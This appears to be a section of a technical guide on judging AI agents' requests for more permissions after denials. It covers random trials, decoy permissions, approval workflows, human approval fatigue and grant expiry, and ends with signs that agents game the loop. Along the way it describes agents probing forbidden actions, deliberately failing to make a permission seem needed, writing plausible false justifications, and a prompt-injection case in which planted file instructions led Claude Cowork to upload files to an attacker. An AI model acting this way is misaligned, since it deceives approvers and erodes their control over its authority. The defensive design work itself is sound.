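The restrictions in Boundary-Bench lowered success on the image-recognition task from 90% to 29%. About ten tasks in each half would be enough to detect an effect that large. Across all the tasks whose usual solution the policy blocked, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and detecting that smaller effect would take about 150 tasks in each half. A team that does the work once a week would need almost six years to run that many, so it should rely on replays and the owner's judgement instead.

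The choice of tasks for the trial must not depend on which agents were refused. If only tasks with denials could enter, each forbidden attempt would give an agent a chance at a new permission, which would encourage probing. Agents also shouldn't know that a trial is under way, because an agent without the permission could fail on purpose to make the permission seem necessary.

Each task should also start in a fresh workspace. In AISI's tests, agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Leftovers like these could help the agents without the permission and hide a real difference between the two halves. A trial is suitable only for actions that someone can undo and that the owner might approve anyway, so it should not be used for actions like deleting production databases.

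### Decoys that no task requires

Decoys test whether an agent is trustworthy more than whether it needs a permission. A *honeytoken* is a fake item, such as a password or customer record, that no legitimate work requires, so any use of it is suspicious. In *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control*, Balogun and Takabi review several kinds, including fake files, false passwords stored among the real ones, and fake permissions. They build on a design that shows decoys to a user the gate has just refused and monitors whether the user tries to access them.

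The list of permissions an agent can request might include a decoy, such as "export payroll records", that gives access to nothing real. An agent correcting an installation guide has no reason to request it, so if it does, someone should read the session. They might learn, for example, that the agent requested the export two minutes after reading a public comment. That would cast doubt on the session's other requests, but it wouldn't prove that the guide could be published without write access.

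Decoys also cause false alarms. Tracebit, which sells decoys, lists some innocent explanations in *Detection scenarios*, such as opening a decoy file by accident during a search or using a decoy credential to get around a broken process. Agents are especially prone to opening decoy files by accident, because a single command can search every file in a project for a phrase. A request for a decoy permission, or an attempt to log in with a decoy password, is therefore stronger evidence than an opened file.

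Even a good decoy can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten of 10,000 sessions involve misuse. Suppose also that one in five of those sessions uses the decoy, compared with one in 1,000 honest ones:

```
misuse:        10 × 0.2       =   2 alarms
honest work:   9,990 × 0.001  =  10 alarms

share of alarms that are real:  2 / 12  =  17%
```

In this example, the decoy is 200 times as likely to be used in a session with misuse as in one without, but five out of six alarms are still false. An unused decoy is also weak evidence that there was no misuse, because it went unused in eight of the ten sessions with misuse.

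An agent that recognises a decoy can avoid it. Balogun and Takabi's earlier design generates decoys close in meaning to real items so that insiders can't tell them apart. This could backfire with agents, because an honest one might easily confuse "write documentation" with a decoy called "edit documentation". A better decoy looks like a real permission but clearly belongs to someone else's job.

### Changing the approval rule

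Whether a task needs a permission depends on the task and the current policy. It doesn't depend on how the organisation decides requests, so a new approval rule shouldn't change how many tasks need a permission. Suppose an organisation announces that it will approve a request only after the agent has tried three alternatives. With invented numbers, and the same amount and kind of work in both months, its records might look like this:

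| Alternatives tried before the request | Requests in the month before | Requests in the month after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None or one | 50 | 10 |
| Two | 20 | 5 |
| Three | 15 | 95 |
| Four or more | 15 | 20 |

The cluster at exactly three suggests that the agents, or the people who write their instructions, have adapted to the rule. Some agents may now be trying alternatives they should have tried all along, so the adaptation isn't necessarily bad. The increase in the total from 100 to 130 is harder to explain by need. A reviewer can check whether the extra requests come from tasks with a known compliant solution.

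A new model or a change in the work could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, the organisation can introduce the rule in half of its projects, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. If the two groups don't differ, the agents may just not have had a chance to adapt. Agents without memory won't respond to a new rule until somebody retrains them or rewrites their instructions, so the comparison is worth repeating after either.

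A more deliberate version of this test would put a price on authority. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents given no information about privilege, agents told to prefer less of it, agents shown the cost of each permission, and agents shown the costs and held to a budget. The study would measure completed tasks, unnecessary use of powerful tools, and how much extra authority agents hold and for how long. If agents made fewer requests when shown the costs but completed as many tasks, most of the requests they dropped were probably for convenience. If they also completed fewer tasks, the price would be deterring requests for authority they needed.

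### Forty denials, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. Over one week, the documentation team's agents receive 40 denials. After removing retries and grouping the rest, a reviewer finds six distinct actions across nine tasks. Some tasks involve more than one action, so the task column adds up to more than nine.

| Refused action | Denials | Tasks | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
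| Download from an unlisted package server | 21 | 2 | Ruled out by finding another route |
| Write to the docs folder in acme/widget | 6 | 4 | Need confirmed |
| Read customers' support tickets | 5 | 2 | Ruled out by the owner |
| Start a rebuild of the website | 3 | 3 | Ruled out by a random trial |
| Send data to an outside server | 3 | 1 | Ruled out by reading the task |
| Write to the docs folder in acme/widgets | 2 | 1 | Ruled out by reading the task |

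The reviewer first sets aside the two actions that the tasks don't seem to call for, which leaves four. The agent that tried to write to acme/widgets had the repository's name wrong. The attempt to send data outside came right after the agent read a stranger's comment, so someone investigates that session.

A replay shows that a permitted server has the same package, so the action that accounts for more than half of the denials needs no new permission. Instead of writing to the docs folder, the agent could leave the file for a person to upload. But the guide has to go out overnight, when nobody is there to upload it, so that alternative isn't acceptable. That leaves three actions that may need new permission.

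The owners of the two tasks that involved support tickets say they wanted examples from the public forum. That rules out a fourth action and leaves two. The reviewer then runs a trial on 40 nightly updates. Agents with permission to write to the docs folder publish 18 of 20 guides by morning, while only three of 20 go out without it, on nights when somebody is working late. In a second trial, every agent can write to the folder and half can also rebuild the website. The two halves do about equally well, with 18 of 20 and 17 of 20 guides published, because the website rebuilds itself before morning anyway.

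None of the sessions that tried the one remaining action touched a decoy, and requests for it continue at about four tasks a week after the team tightens its approval rule. Neither result proves much alone, but neither gives a reason to doubt the trial. The 40 denials have produced one well-supported need, to write to one folder in one repository, whereas a tool that ranked them by volume would have proposed the package server first.

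Requiring every request to pass every test would reject too many genuine needs. If each of six tests independently rejected 10% of them, only 53% would pass all six. A successful run without the permission can immediately show that the agent doesn't need it, whereas a missing prediction or a touched decoy should only prompt a closer look. The testing effort should also match the stakes. Permission to upload one file tonight may justify a quick question to the owner, while standing write access to a public repository could justify a trial.

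### Needs that should stay unmet

Approving even the well-supported request could be wrong. If the company forbids agents from changing public repositories without human review, the trial shows how much that rule hinders the agent's work, but not that the rule is mistaken.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the task is to move private code into a public repository. An agent that has already read untrusted text would need both sensitive data and a way to publish it, and their design forbids that combination. No replay will reveal another route, because publishing the code is the task. The owner can approve a specific exception, or have a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a separate session. Otherwise the agent should stay blocked.

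More evidence that agents need access to complete a task doesn't show that the task should be done. If four teams ask their agents to email customer records to an outside consultant, every test may confirm that the agents need access to the records, but the company may still be right to leave all four tasks undone.

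## Deciding a request for more authority

Good tests can show that an agent needs a permission to do its task, but somebody still has to decide whether to grant it. That decision can go wrong even when the evidence is sound. An approver might accept a rule that allows more than the agent needs, or click "approve" without reading it. An approval given on Monday may also no longer make sense when the agent acts on Friday.

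AuthZEN is a standard way for one program to ask another whether an action is permitted. McGuinness is drafting an AuthZEN profile that adds a way to apply for permission after a refusal, and it covers every step from the refusal to the decision. The profile has careful rules for the problem of late use, but mostly leaves the other two problems to whoever adopts it.

### From a refusal to a fresh decision

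In the profile, the gate has two parts. An enforcement point, such as the proxy in the documentation example, blocks actions or lets them through. A decision point applies the policy and tells the enforcement point which to do. A separate request service handles applications. If the documentation team used the profile, an application would go like this:

1. The proxy asks whether the agent may write to the installation guide, and the decision point answers no. The answer includes an offer to accept a request, with a deadline. The proxy must still block the write. If the answer includes no offer, the agent has nothing to apply for.
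2. The agent's software submits a request that names the user, the file and the action. It can add a reason and an end date. It also sends back proof of the original refusal, such as a signed token, and the request service rejects the request if it doesn't match that proof.
3. The service returns a tracking number, and the agent can do other work while it waits.
4. A person or a program approves or rejects the request.
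5. If the request succeeds, the proxy asks the decision point again and includes the approval. The decision point applies the policy as it stands at that moment, and the agent can write to the file only if the new answer is yes.

The proof in the second step ties the request to one refused action. If the proxy stops an agent from writing to the docs folder, the agent can't use that refusal to apply for access to the release scripts folder. In McGuinness's example, the offer lapses ten minutes after the refusal, although approval may take days. If the software sends the same request twice, the service should return the pending one instead of opening another, so automatic retries don't add duplicates to the approver's queue.

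Approval creates the missing authority, but a fresh decision when the agent acts determines whether it may use that authority. In a post about the draft, McGuinness describes a common alternative in which somebody asks for approval in a chat channel, a colleague glances at the request and agrees, and someone adds the action to a list of permitted ones. Nobody checks again when the agent acts, and the entry stays on the list. Under the profile, if the company starts a release freeze after the approval, the decision point can still refuse the write. It can also signal the agent's software to apply again if the approval has expired, wait if the permission isn't in place yet, or stop if current policy forbids the action.

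By default, an approval covers only the refused action, but the approver can make it much wider. In one of McGuinness's examples, an agent is preparing a renewal report for a single customer when the decision point refuses it a tool that searches customer accounts. A few hours later, the agent's owner approves every tool of that class for seven days, although the only stated reason is one customer's report. McGuinness argues for such approvals on the grounds that agents may need so many small permissions that reviewing each one would overwhelm people. That is a real problem, but a week of access to a whole class of tools can also make probing worthwhile.

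The profile doesn't define how an approver should judge need. The request service must check that the approver is eligible, including under any rule against approving one's own request, but nobody has to show that the task requires the permission. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule, a risk score or another AI model. A service that approved every request immediately could apparently still follow the profile. McGuinness deliberately left these choices out because organisations already have their own approval systems. That is reasonable for a technical standard, but it means that a company's use of the profile is little evidence that its approvals are based on need. Olivier, who co-chairs the working group, reports that the role of human approval was among the most discussed topics at the group's conference sessions in June 2026.

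The profile is also unfinished. The OpenID Foundation announced its adoption as a working group draft in June 2026. Baran (2026) dates a later version, still called Draft 1, to July 27 in *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny*, an article for the authorisation company Cerbos. Baran wrote in late August that nothing implemented it yet.

Baran warns that if the enforcement point stores an approval and reuses it without requesting a new decision, the approval becomes the standing permission that the design was meant to avoid. A refusal can also reveal too much. For example, a stranger who is told that an account's owner must approve the request learns that the account exists.

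Agents add a further difficulty, because each offer to apply for access reveals a limit that might be changed. An agent that tries many actions could learn which ones are worth applying for. The decision point should therefore make an offer only if someone has already decided that this agent may apply for this kind of access.

### How companies lend authority to people

Many companies already make that decision in advance for their employees. Under *just-in-time elevation*, people normally work with few privileges and receive more for a limited time when a job requires them. In the system described in Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, an administrator first creates an entitlement, which lists who may apply, which roles they can receive and the maximum duration. It also sets whether they must give a reason and whether they need approval. Only people on the list can apply,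 so repeated refusals don't make anyone eligible.

According to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, nobody can approve their own request, one approver's refusal ends the request, and an ordinary request expires if nobody answers within 24 hours. For riskier access, an administrator can require two levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each.

A sample record in the guide shows a useful review, in which the approver checked a fact outside the request. An employee asks to be storage administrator for an hour to rename a file, and cites a numbered issue. About a minute and a half later, the approver refuses because someone has already resolved the issue. In two other samples, the approvers give reasons that would fit almost any request: "Access allowed under existing policy" and "Approved escalation".

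The first sample is also weak because a storage administrator can do far more than rename a file. Applicants can narrow a request, but only to roles and resources already in the entitlement, so anyone who wants small grants has to create small entitlements.

Much of this carries over to agents, and Google Cloud already lets agents apply for more authority. An eligibility list and a time limit work the same way for a program as for a person. The rule that an unanswered request lapses may matter even more for agents, because they can produce requests faster than anyone can answer them.

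Requiring a written justification works less well for AI agents than for employees. An employee who invents a reason has to put at least a little effort into writing it and risks being found out by a colleague. An agent can write a plausible justification effortlessly and reword it after every rejection. It may also give a false reason by mistake, because it misread the task or found the reason in a stranger's comment. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* notes that phone users are much more comfortable with a request when they know the reason for it. A well-written reason may therefore win approval even if the agent doesn't need the authority.

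A reference that the approver can look up is more useful than the agent's explanation. The request could cite a ticket, and a program could check that a person wrote it, it is still open, and it names the repository. Google Cloud suggests that automated approvers check tickets this way. The check is useless if the agent can create tickets itself.

The ban on approving one's own request also protects less when the requester and approver are agents than when they are people. Two agents with separate accounts satisfy the rule even if both run the same model, and an instruction planted in the request could mislead both. McGuinness applies the eligibility rules to automated approvers too, but separate accounts aren't enough. The approving agent should get the task from the person who assigned it and the refused action from the gate's log, not from the requesting agent's summary.

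Emergencies also need different treatment. Google's system can let selected people get emergency access without waiting for approval, but an agent with the same option could call anything an emergency. In McGuinness's profile, the emergency label is only a request for faster handling and doesn't override the decision. An organisation could go further and let only people use the label.

### How carefully people approve

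Human approval adds protection only if people look at what they are approving. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and a user may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people are more willing to say no when they judge a whole piece of work.

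In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. The published counts also show how often the testers and the classifier disagreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
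| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 89.6%. On this kind of prompt, adding the person would have made almost no difference.

People also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

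Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and someone responsible for a production database would probably review the commands more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. On the ambiguous requests that Yang, Zhou and colleagues used, classifiers barely distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

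Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode.

Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A system that asks about every small action may therefore end up under less human control than one that asks rarely.

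None of these studies tested how well people judge a capability proposal. A proposal resembles a plan more than a prompt to approve a command, because people can review it with its context and outside the rush of a task, but a mistake in judging it lasts longer. The results support dividing the work between programs and people. A program can check every proposal for known dangers, since it doesn't tire. People should decide questions the program can't answer, such as whether the team wants agents to publish to a public repository, and should get few enough of them to read each one.

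A company may also want proof that a person approved at all. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes a proposal to tie evidence of a person's presence and approval to one action. This would make it harder for an agent to fake approval, but it couldn't show that the person had read the request.

### When an agent should stop asking

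Repeated requests give an approver more chances to make a mistake, just as repeated attempts give the gate more chances to fail. An agent that can make unlimited requests will therefore probably get one approved by mistake eventually.

Since Android 11, if a user taps "Deny" more than once for a permission, the system stops showing the dialog when the app asks again. According to Android Developers, this change discourages repeated requests, and apps should keep working as well as they can without the permission and avoid "persistent nagging". An app can explain its request on its own screens, but it can't change the wording of the system's dialog. The same restriction would suit agents, because an approver should see a description that the system generated from the proposed rule.

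Google's Chrome browser has applied a similar idea to websites since 2020. It shows a quieter notification prompt if most users turn down the site's requests, or if the current user usually refuses such requests.

Google also tells app developers how often users refuse their apps' permission requests. If a user decides about the same permission several times in a day, only the final decision counts, much as a reviewer of agent logs would remove retries. Android Developers' *Permission Denials* interprets an unusually high denial rate as a sign that users don't think the benefits are worth the exposure, which suggests that the app should ask for less. In a denial-driven loop, a similar log is instead treated as evidence that the agent needs more authority.

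These rules can't simply be copied for agents, because a refusal on a phone comes from the person whose data is at stake, while an agent is often blocked by a rule that somebody wrote without the current task in mind. The limit should therefore count rejections by an approver who has considered the request, not denials by the gate.

A reasonable limit would be two rejections for the same action on the same target. After that, the request service would accept no further requests for it until the task's owner reopens the question or someone changes the relevant policy. The count has to cover all sessions and be based on the structured rule, not the agent's wording. A narrower version that the approver invites shouldn't count as a repeat.

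### A decision procedure

The approver needs a record that is useful even if the agent's explanation is wrong. For the installation guide, it might look like this:

```
FROM THE GATE
refused:      PUT docs/install.md in acme/widget, at 01:12
rule:         GitHub access is read-only
read before:  a public comment thread

FROM PEOPLE
task:         "Correct the installation guide and publish it tonight."
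owner:        documentation lead, who confirms the write is part of it

FROM TESTS
other route:  a person can upload the file, but only in the morning

PROPOSED CHANGE
allow:        PUT docs/install.md in acme/widget
adds:         write access to a public repository
rejected:     no earlier requests for this file

FROM THE AGENT
reason:       "The guide includes a command that no longer exists."
```

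The agent's reason comes last so that the approver reads the facts first. The record also says what the agent had read, because an approver who knows about the comment thread has a reason to examine the new text closely. With this record, the organisation can work through the request in order:

1. Correct any mistake in the gate. If a rule contains a misspelling, or the agent's software left out a fact it already had, nobody needs to grant anything.
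2. Stop if the action is one that no agent may request, or if approvers have already rejected it twice.
3. Look for evidence of need that the agent couldn't produce just by trying again. If there is none, send the request back for testing.
4. Decide whether a rule or a person should answer it.
5. Record who decided, what exactly they permitted, when it ends and why. The reason should include a fact that someone else can check.

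The fourth step depends mainly on how much harm a mistaken approval could cause:

| Who decides | What kind of request | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed rule | Somebody listed the access in advance for this type of task, the action is easy to undo, it exposes nothing outside the company, and the access ends with the task | Reading a second internal repository that the owner's ticket names |
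| One person | The action affects people outside the team, or nobody has considered it before | Publishing one file in a public repository |
| Two people | The action is hard to undo, or the access will outlast the task | Writing to a public repository every night |
| Nobody | The change would weaken the gate, its logs or the approval rules, or break an absolute prohibition | Sending customer records to an address from a stranger's comment |

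A rule of this kind approves only the requests that somebody has thought about and put on a list, and it sends everything else to a person. OpenShell's automatic mode approves anything its four checks don't flag.

"Nobody" means that the agent has no way to apply for more authority. People can still change the policy through the organisation's usual process, or carry out the action themselves. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

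In the documentation example, the gate applied its rule correctly, no approver has rejected the request before, and testing revealed no other way to publish overnight. The change would affect a public repository, so the request goes to a person. The documentation lead can confirm that the task calls for the write, but the repository's maintainer should decide whether to allow it.

Nobody is there at 01:12 to approve the request or upload the file. When the maintainer reads the request in the morning, the simplest response is to check the correction and upload it by hand. The guide is a few hours late, but the agent needs no new permission. If the new text tells users to download a script from a stranger's address, the maintainer rejects it and asks someone to investigate the session.

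For later updates, the agent could finish its correction in the afternoon and request access then. Google Cloud's system lets applicants schedule access up to seven days ahead. A similar system would let the maintainer read the text during the day and approve one write for that night. The approval should cover only that exact text, since general permission to write to the file would let the agent save something else. In McGuinness's profile, the decision point can require details of the request to match, so the team could include a digital fingerprint of the text. If the agent changed a word after the approval, the fingerprint would no longer match and the decision point wouldn't apply the approval.

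Some updates may depend on work that the agent does overnight. The maintainer can't read these updates in advance, so the agent would need standing access to the docs folder. Two people should decide whether to grant it, and they could use the results of the random trial on nightly updates.

If the company requires a person to review every change that an agent makes to a public repository, the agent shouldn't be able to request that access. It could instead request permission to write to a separate branch, a parallel version of the files that a person merges into the main one in the morning. The proxy couldn't confine the agent to that branch, because its rule covers only a request's method and path, and GitHub takes the branch name from the body. The maintainer would also have to protect the main branch in GitHub's settings. If the documentation lead can't wait until morning for the guide,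 the lead can take the trial results to whoever is responsible for the rule and ask for an exception.

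## Checking and withdrawing what was granted

Suppose two people approve standing write access to the docs folder, and three months later the team moves its guides to another repository. The agents stop using the old permission, but it still works. No task fails and the gate has no refusals to log, whereas the team would have learned by the next morning if the agents had lacked a permission they needed.

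### Why excess authority stays hidden

Human users behave in much the same way. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) point out in *Multiview* that people tell an administrator when the system refuses them but rarely notice or complain about permissions they don't need. The administrator may discover the excess permissions only after an attacker has used them.

If denials are the only information used to adjust an agent's permissions, the log can provide reasons to add permissions but none to remove them, so the agent's authority tends to widen even if every approver is careful. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on people noticing mistaken refusals. When somebody fixes such a refusal by granting too much, the excess permission is a new mistake that people don't see.

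*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that 38.1% of the fixes it examined introduced a security misconfiguration, according to Shen and colleagues. In one of their examples, a volunteer can't open the 2021 applications. The administrator could allow access to that folder alone, allow access to the applications from every year, or add the volunteer to the staff group. All three changes remove the error, so a successful retry doesn't show that the fix was right.

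Shen and colleagues also had 20 people fix five such problems. Without help, 44% of the fixes were insecure, compared with 2% when people had a report listing alternative changes and what else each would allow. The study was small, but the difference is large enough to justify showing approvers the same information about a capability proposal.

Research on agents has mostly neglected how to withdraw permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it or letting it lapse. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke earlier permissions. Most of the five commercial agents it examined allow this, but users still have to remember to make the changes.

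### How permissions pile up

Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis of cloud services, in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of about 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they should have had. These figures show that excess authority is common, but they are weaker evidence of how it builds up.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. Over 60% of the accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. More than 80% of accounts belonging to programs rather than people were inactive, twice the share in 2021, which suggests that unused access was accumulating. Microsoft was selling a product to find and remove such access, and the organisations it assessed may not be typical.

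Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* found that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used, and that the total was 22% higher than in 2022. Some of that increase may come from new cloud services, which bring new permissions.

The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is an automated job that might test or publish a project's code. GitHub gave workflows write access by default, and only about 900 of the 447,238 workflows set their own permissions. The other 99.8% kept the default. The researchers considered write access excessive on principle, but some workflows probably needed it, because the researchers had collected repositories where workflows were expected to make changes.

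Defaults like this are slow to change. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin followed 18,938 workflows in active, fairly popular projects. The share that specified no permissions, and so relied on whatever the default allowed, fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

Claude Code's users provide clearer evidence of growth. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command through an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users, which would mean 48% of active users had a rule this broad,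 or only of those with a rule, which would mean about 24% did.

People who set these rules aren't necessarily being careless. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more, so some may be deliberately replacing prompts with supervision. But a rule still applies when the person who set it isn't watching. The same may be true of clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command, which some of the 62% of users did instead of bypassing checks altogether.

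Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Products also differ in how much one approval covers. *When Consent Outlives Context* found that OpenCode stores the exact command, while Goose stores an approval under the tool's name, which helps explain why Goose's later prompts disappeared after a single task.

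### Letting grants expire

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measured how much authority agents hold beyond what each step requires. In their simplest example, an agent reads a file (R), changes a configuration (C) and sends a message (M), with a separate permission for each step:

```
                          step 1   step 2   step 3   unneeded
all granted at the start  R C M    R C M    R C M    2+2+2 = 6
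granted when needed,
  never withdrawn         R        R C      R C M    0+1+2 = 3
withdrawn after each step R        C        M        0+0+0 = 0
```

A denial-driven loop without expiry resembles the second row. Across 12 longer workflows, the three methods averaged 26, 13 and 0 on the same measure. Granting on demand halved the total because agents no longer held permissions before they needed them. It didn't change how long agents kept permissions after last using them, which accounted for an average of 13 under both of the first two methods.

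The researchers also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task. After the agent had sent its one approved message, it read a planted receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted and in none of the three where it had expired. Every run completed the required steps. But the researchers had specified exactly what each step needed, and none of the 12 workflows needed the same permission twice. Agents doing ordinary work often need a permission more than once, so very short grants would mean repeated requests.

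A sensible default is for a grant to end with its task, which also means an agent gains little by probing. Within a task, Parkinson and colleagues suggest shorter time limits for more powerful permissions. Their example allows 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and the same formula gives about seven for administration. The credential should expire with the grant, because a cached token may otherwise keep working after the policy changes.

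Some events should stop a grant before it expires. Surapani and colleagues list a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a leaked credential, abnormal calls, and a change to the model or its prompt. They also distinguish suspending an agent's identity from retiring it, and would keep the records in both cases. Suspension is a good response to a model update, since the update may turn out to be harmless. Zhang and Zhang propose counting how often harmless changes suspend grants and how often users have to authorise the agent again, but they haven't yet measured either.

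### Removing what nobody uses

Some recurring work needs a longer grant. Parkinson and colleagues propose removing standing permissions that an agent hasn't used during a review period, subject to the owner's decision. The period has to suit the work. If agents need a permission about once a month, at random times, the chance that they happen not to use it is:

```
30 days:   e^-1  =  37%
60 days:   e^-2  =  14%
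90 days:   e^-3  =   5%
```

A 30-day rule would therefore remove many permissions that agents still need. For a yearly task, even 90 days is too short, so it's better to schedule a new grant for the date of the task than to keep one open all year.

A mistaken removal causes a denial, which somebody can notice and correct, so it is reasonable to remove a permission when in doubt unless an interruption would do serious harm. Using a permission is weaker evidence that an agent needs it than disuse is that it doesn't, because the agent may use the permission even though it has another route. It could also avoid losing an unneeded permission by making one pointless call every few weeks.

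### Renewing on fresh evidence

Neither the original approval nor the agent's past use should be enough to renew a grant. Somebody can rerun a recent task without the permission, as Shi and colleagues do for permissions that instruction files request. Their evaluator checks the finished program instead of relying on the agent's claim to have finished. If the run succeeds at an acceptable cost, the grant can lapse. If it fails, the owner should confirm that the work is still going on and that no other way to do it has become available.

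Expiry also produces denials. If the loop treats these as evidence of need, it will restore every grant that an agent tries to use again, and the expiry date will achieve almost nothing. The loop should instead mark these denials in the log and send the requests to the renewal process. If nobody answers a renewal request, the grant should stay expired.

Even good evidence that an agent repeatedly needs some access may not justify granting it permanently. Parkinson and colleagues would let an organisation grant agents some kinds of access only temporarily.

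### Grants that are harmless singly

An owner who approves reasonable permissions one at a time can still grant too much authority overall. Anthropic describes a case, reported by someone outside the company, involving Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent could read files in a folder the user had chosen, and it could contact Anthropic's servers, as it must to function. A malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude read the other files and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account through the approved address.

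Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function reachable there. It now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own token. A reviewer might have found the problem earlier by asking what the two permissions allowed together.

The permissions can also belong to different agents. Suppose the documentation agent can write to the docs folder, and a support agent can read both that folder and customers' tickets. Each set of permissions looks reasonable on its own, but an instruction planted in the docs could reach an agent that handles private data.

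Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs. A program first looks for agents that can message each other, or where one can write something the other can read. In the second case, it compares everything the first agent can write with everything the second can read, and finds the pair of resources with the highest score. The score depends on how far apart the resources are in the company's structure, multiplied by 1 to 2 for sensitivity:

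```
resources have in common    base score    with sensitivity
only the company            1/2           0.5   to 1
a department                1/8           0.125 to 0.25
a project                   1/32          0.03  to 0.06
```

The docs folder and the tickets belong to different departments, so they score at least 0.5. If the organisation sets its threshold at 0.4, this pair of agents goes to a reviewer, while pairs that share a department don't. The score identifies only a possible route for information and doesn't show that any has travelled along it. A dangerous combination inside one project can also score low and be missed.

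Checking pairs by hand soon becomes impractical, since 20 agents make 190 pairs. A program can repeat the check whenever somebody approves a new grant, and a person can review the few pairs it flags.

### Six months with and without expiry

In this invented example, the documentation team approves six new grants each month. Two serve work that will continue, three serve jobs that finish within the month, and one was never necessary. By the end of the month, four of the six are unneeded.

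One version of the loop has no expiry. In the other, every grant comes up for renewal at the end of the month, and the reviewers mistakenly renew a quarter of the unneeded ones:

```
no expiry:     unneeded = last month's + 4
with expiry:   unneeded = last month's × 0.25 + 4
```

| End of month | Needed grants | Unneeded, no expiry | Unneeded, with expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
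| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 5.3 |

If grants never expire, two-thirds of them are unneeded at any given time, and the number of unneeded grants keeps rising. With expiry, that number levels off at 4 / (1 − 0.25), or about 5.3, even though the reviewers make many mistakes.

This takes about 55 renewal decisions over the first five month-ends, 30 of them about grants the team still needs. If the reviewers wrongly end one in ten of those 30, agents lose a needed permission three times, and the table's figures depend on somebody restoring it promptly. If the team instead ended the three job-specific grants when their jobs finished, it would make about 36 renewal decisions and hold only 1.3 unneeded grants at the end.

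The result depends on reviewers reading the requests. If they renewed 97% of the unneeded grants, the rate at which Claude Code users approve prompts, the team would hold 22.3 of them after six months, barely fewer than with no expiry. Removing any grant unused for 90 days would leave about 12, as long as agents didn't keep using grants they no longer needed.

### Signs that the loop is being gamed

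An operator can also look for changes that would make sense if agents, or the people who configure them, had learned what gets approved. All of these changes can have innocent causes:

| Sign | How adaptation could cause it | Innocent change that could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More denials per task, with the same kinds of task | Agents try forbidden actions because attempts sometimes lead to grants | Somebody tightened the policy, or a software update retries more often |
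| Agents seldom use grants after approval | They collect permissions that might help later | The owner cancelled the job, or approval came after the agent had found another route |
| Requests grow broader | Broad requests get approved and save later ones | The team merged two projects, or now assigns larger tasks |
| Justifications converge on wording that reviewers approved before | Agents or their operators copy what worked | The team introduced a template, or the tasks are alike |
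| Attempts at refused actions come earlier in a run | Agents skip the permitted routes | A better model plans faster, or the instructions now describe the obstacle |

Denials per task should count distinct refused actions, so that retries don't inflate the count. For the last sign, recording which permitted routes the agent tried first is more useful than recording how many minutes had passed, because a faster model reaches every step sooner.

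An operator who watches all five measures should expect false alarms. If each one jumps by chance in one month out of ten, independently of the others, at least one will jump in 41% of months. Two or three measures jumping together are more informative, unless a single change explains them all. For example, a new model could easily make agents attempt more, ask for more and do both sooner.

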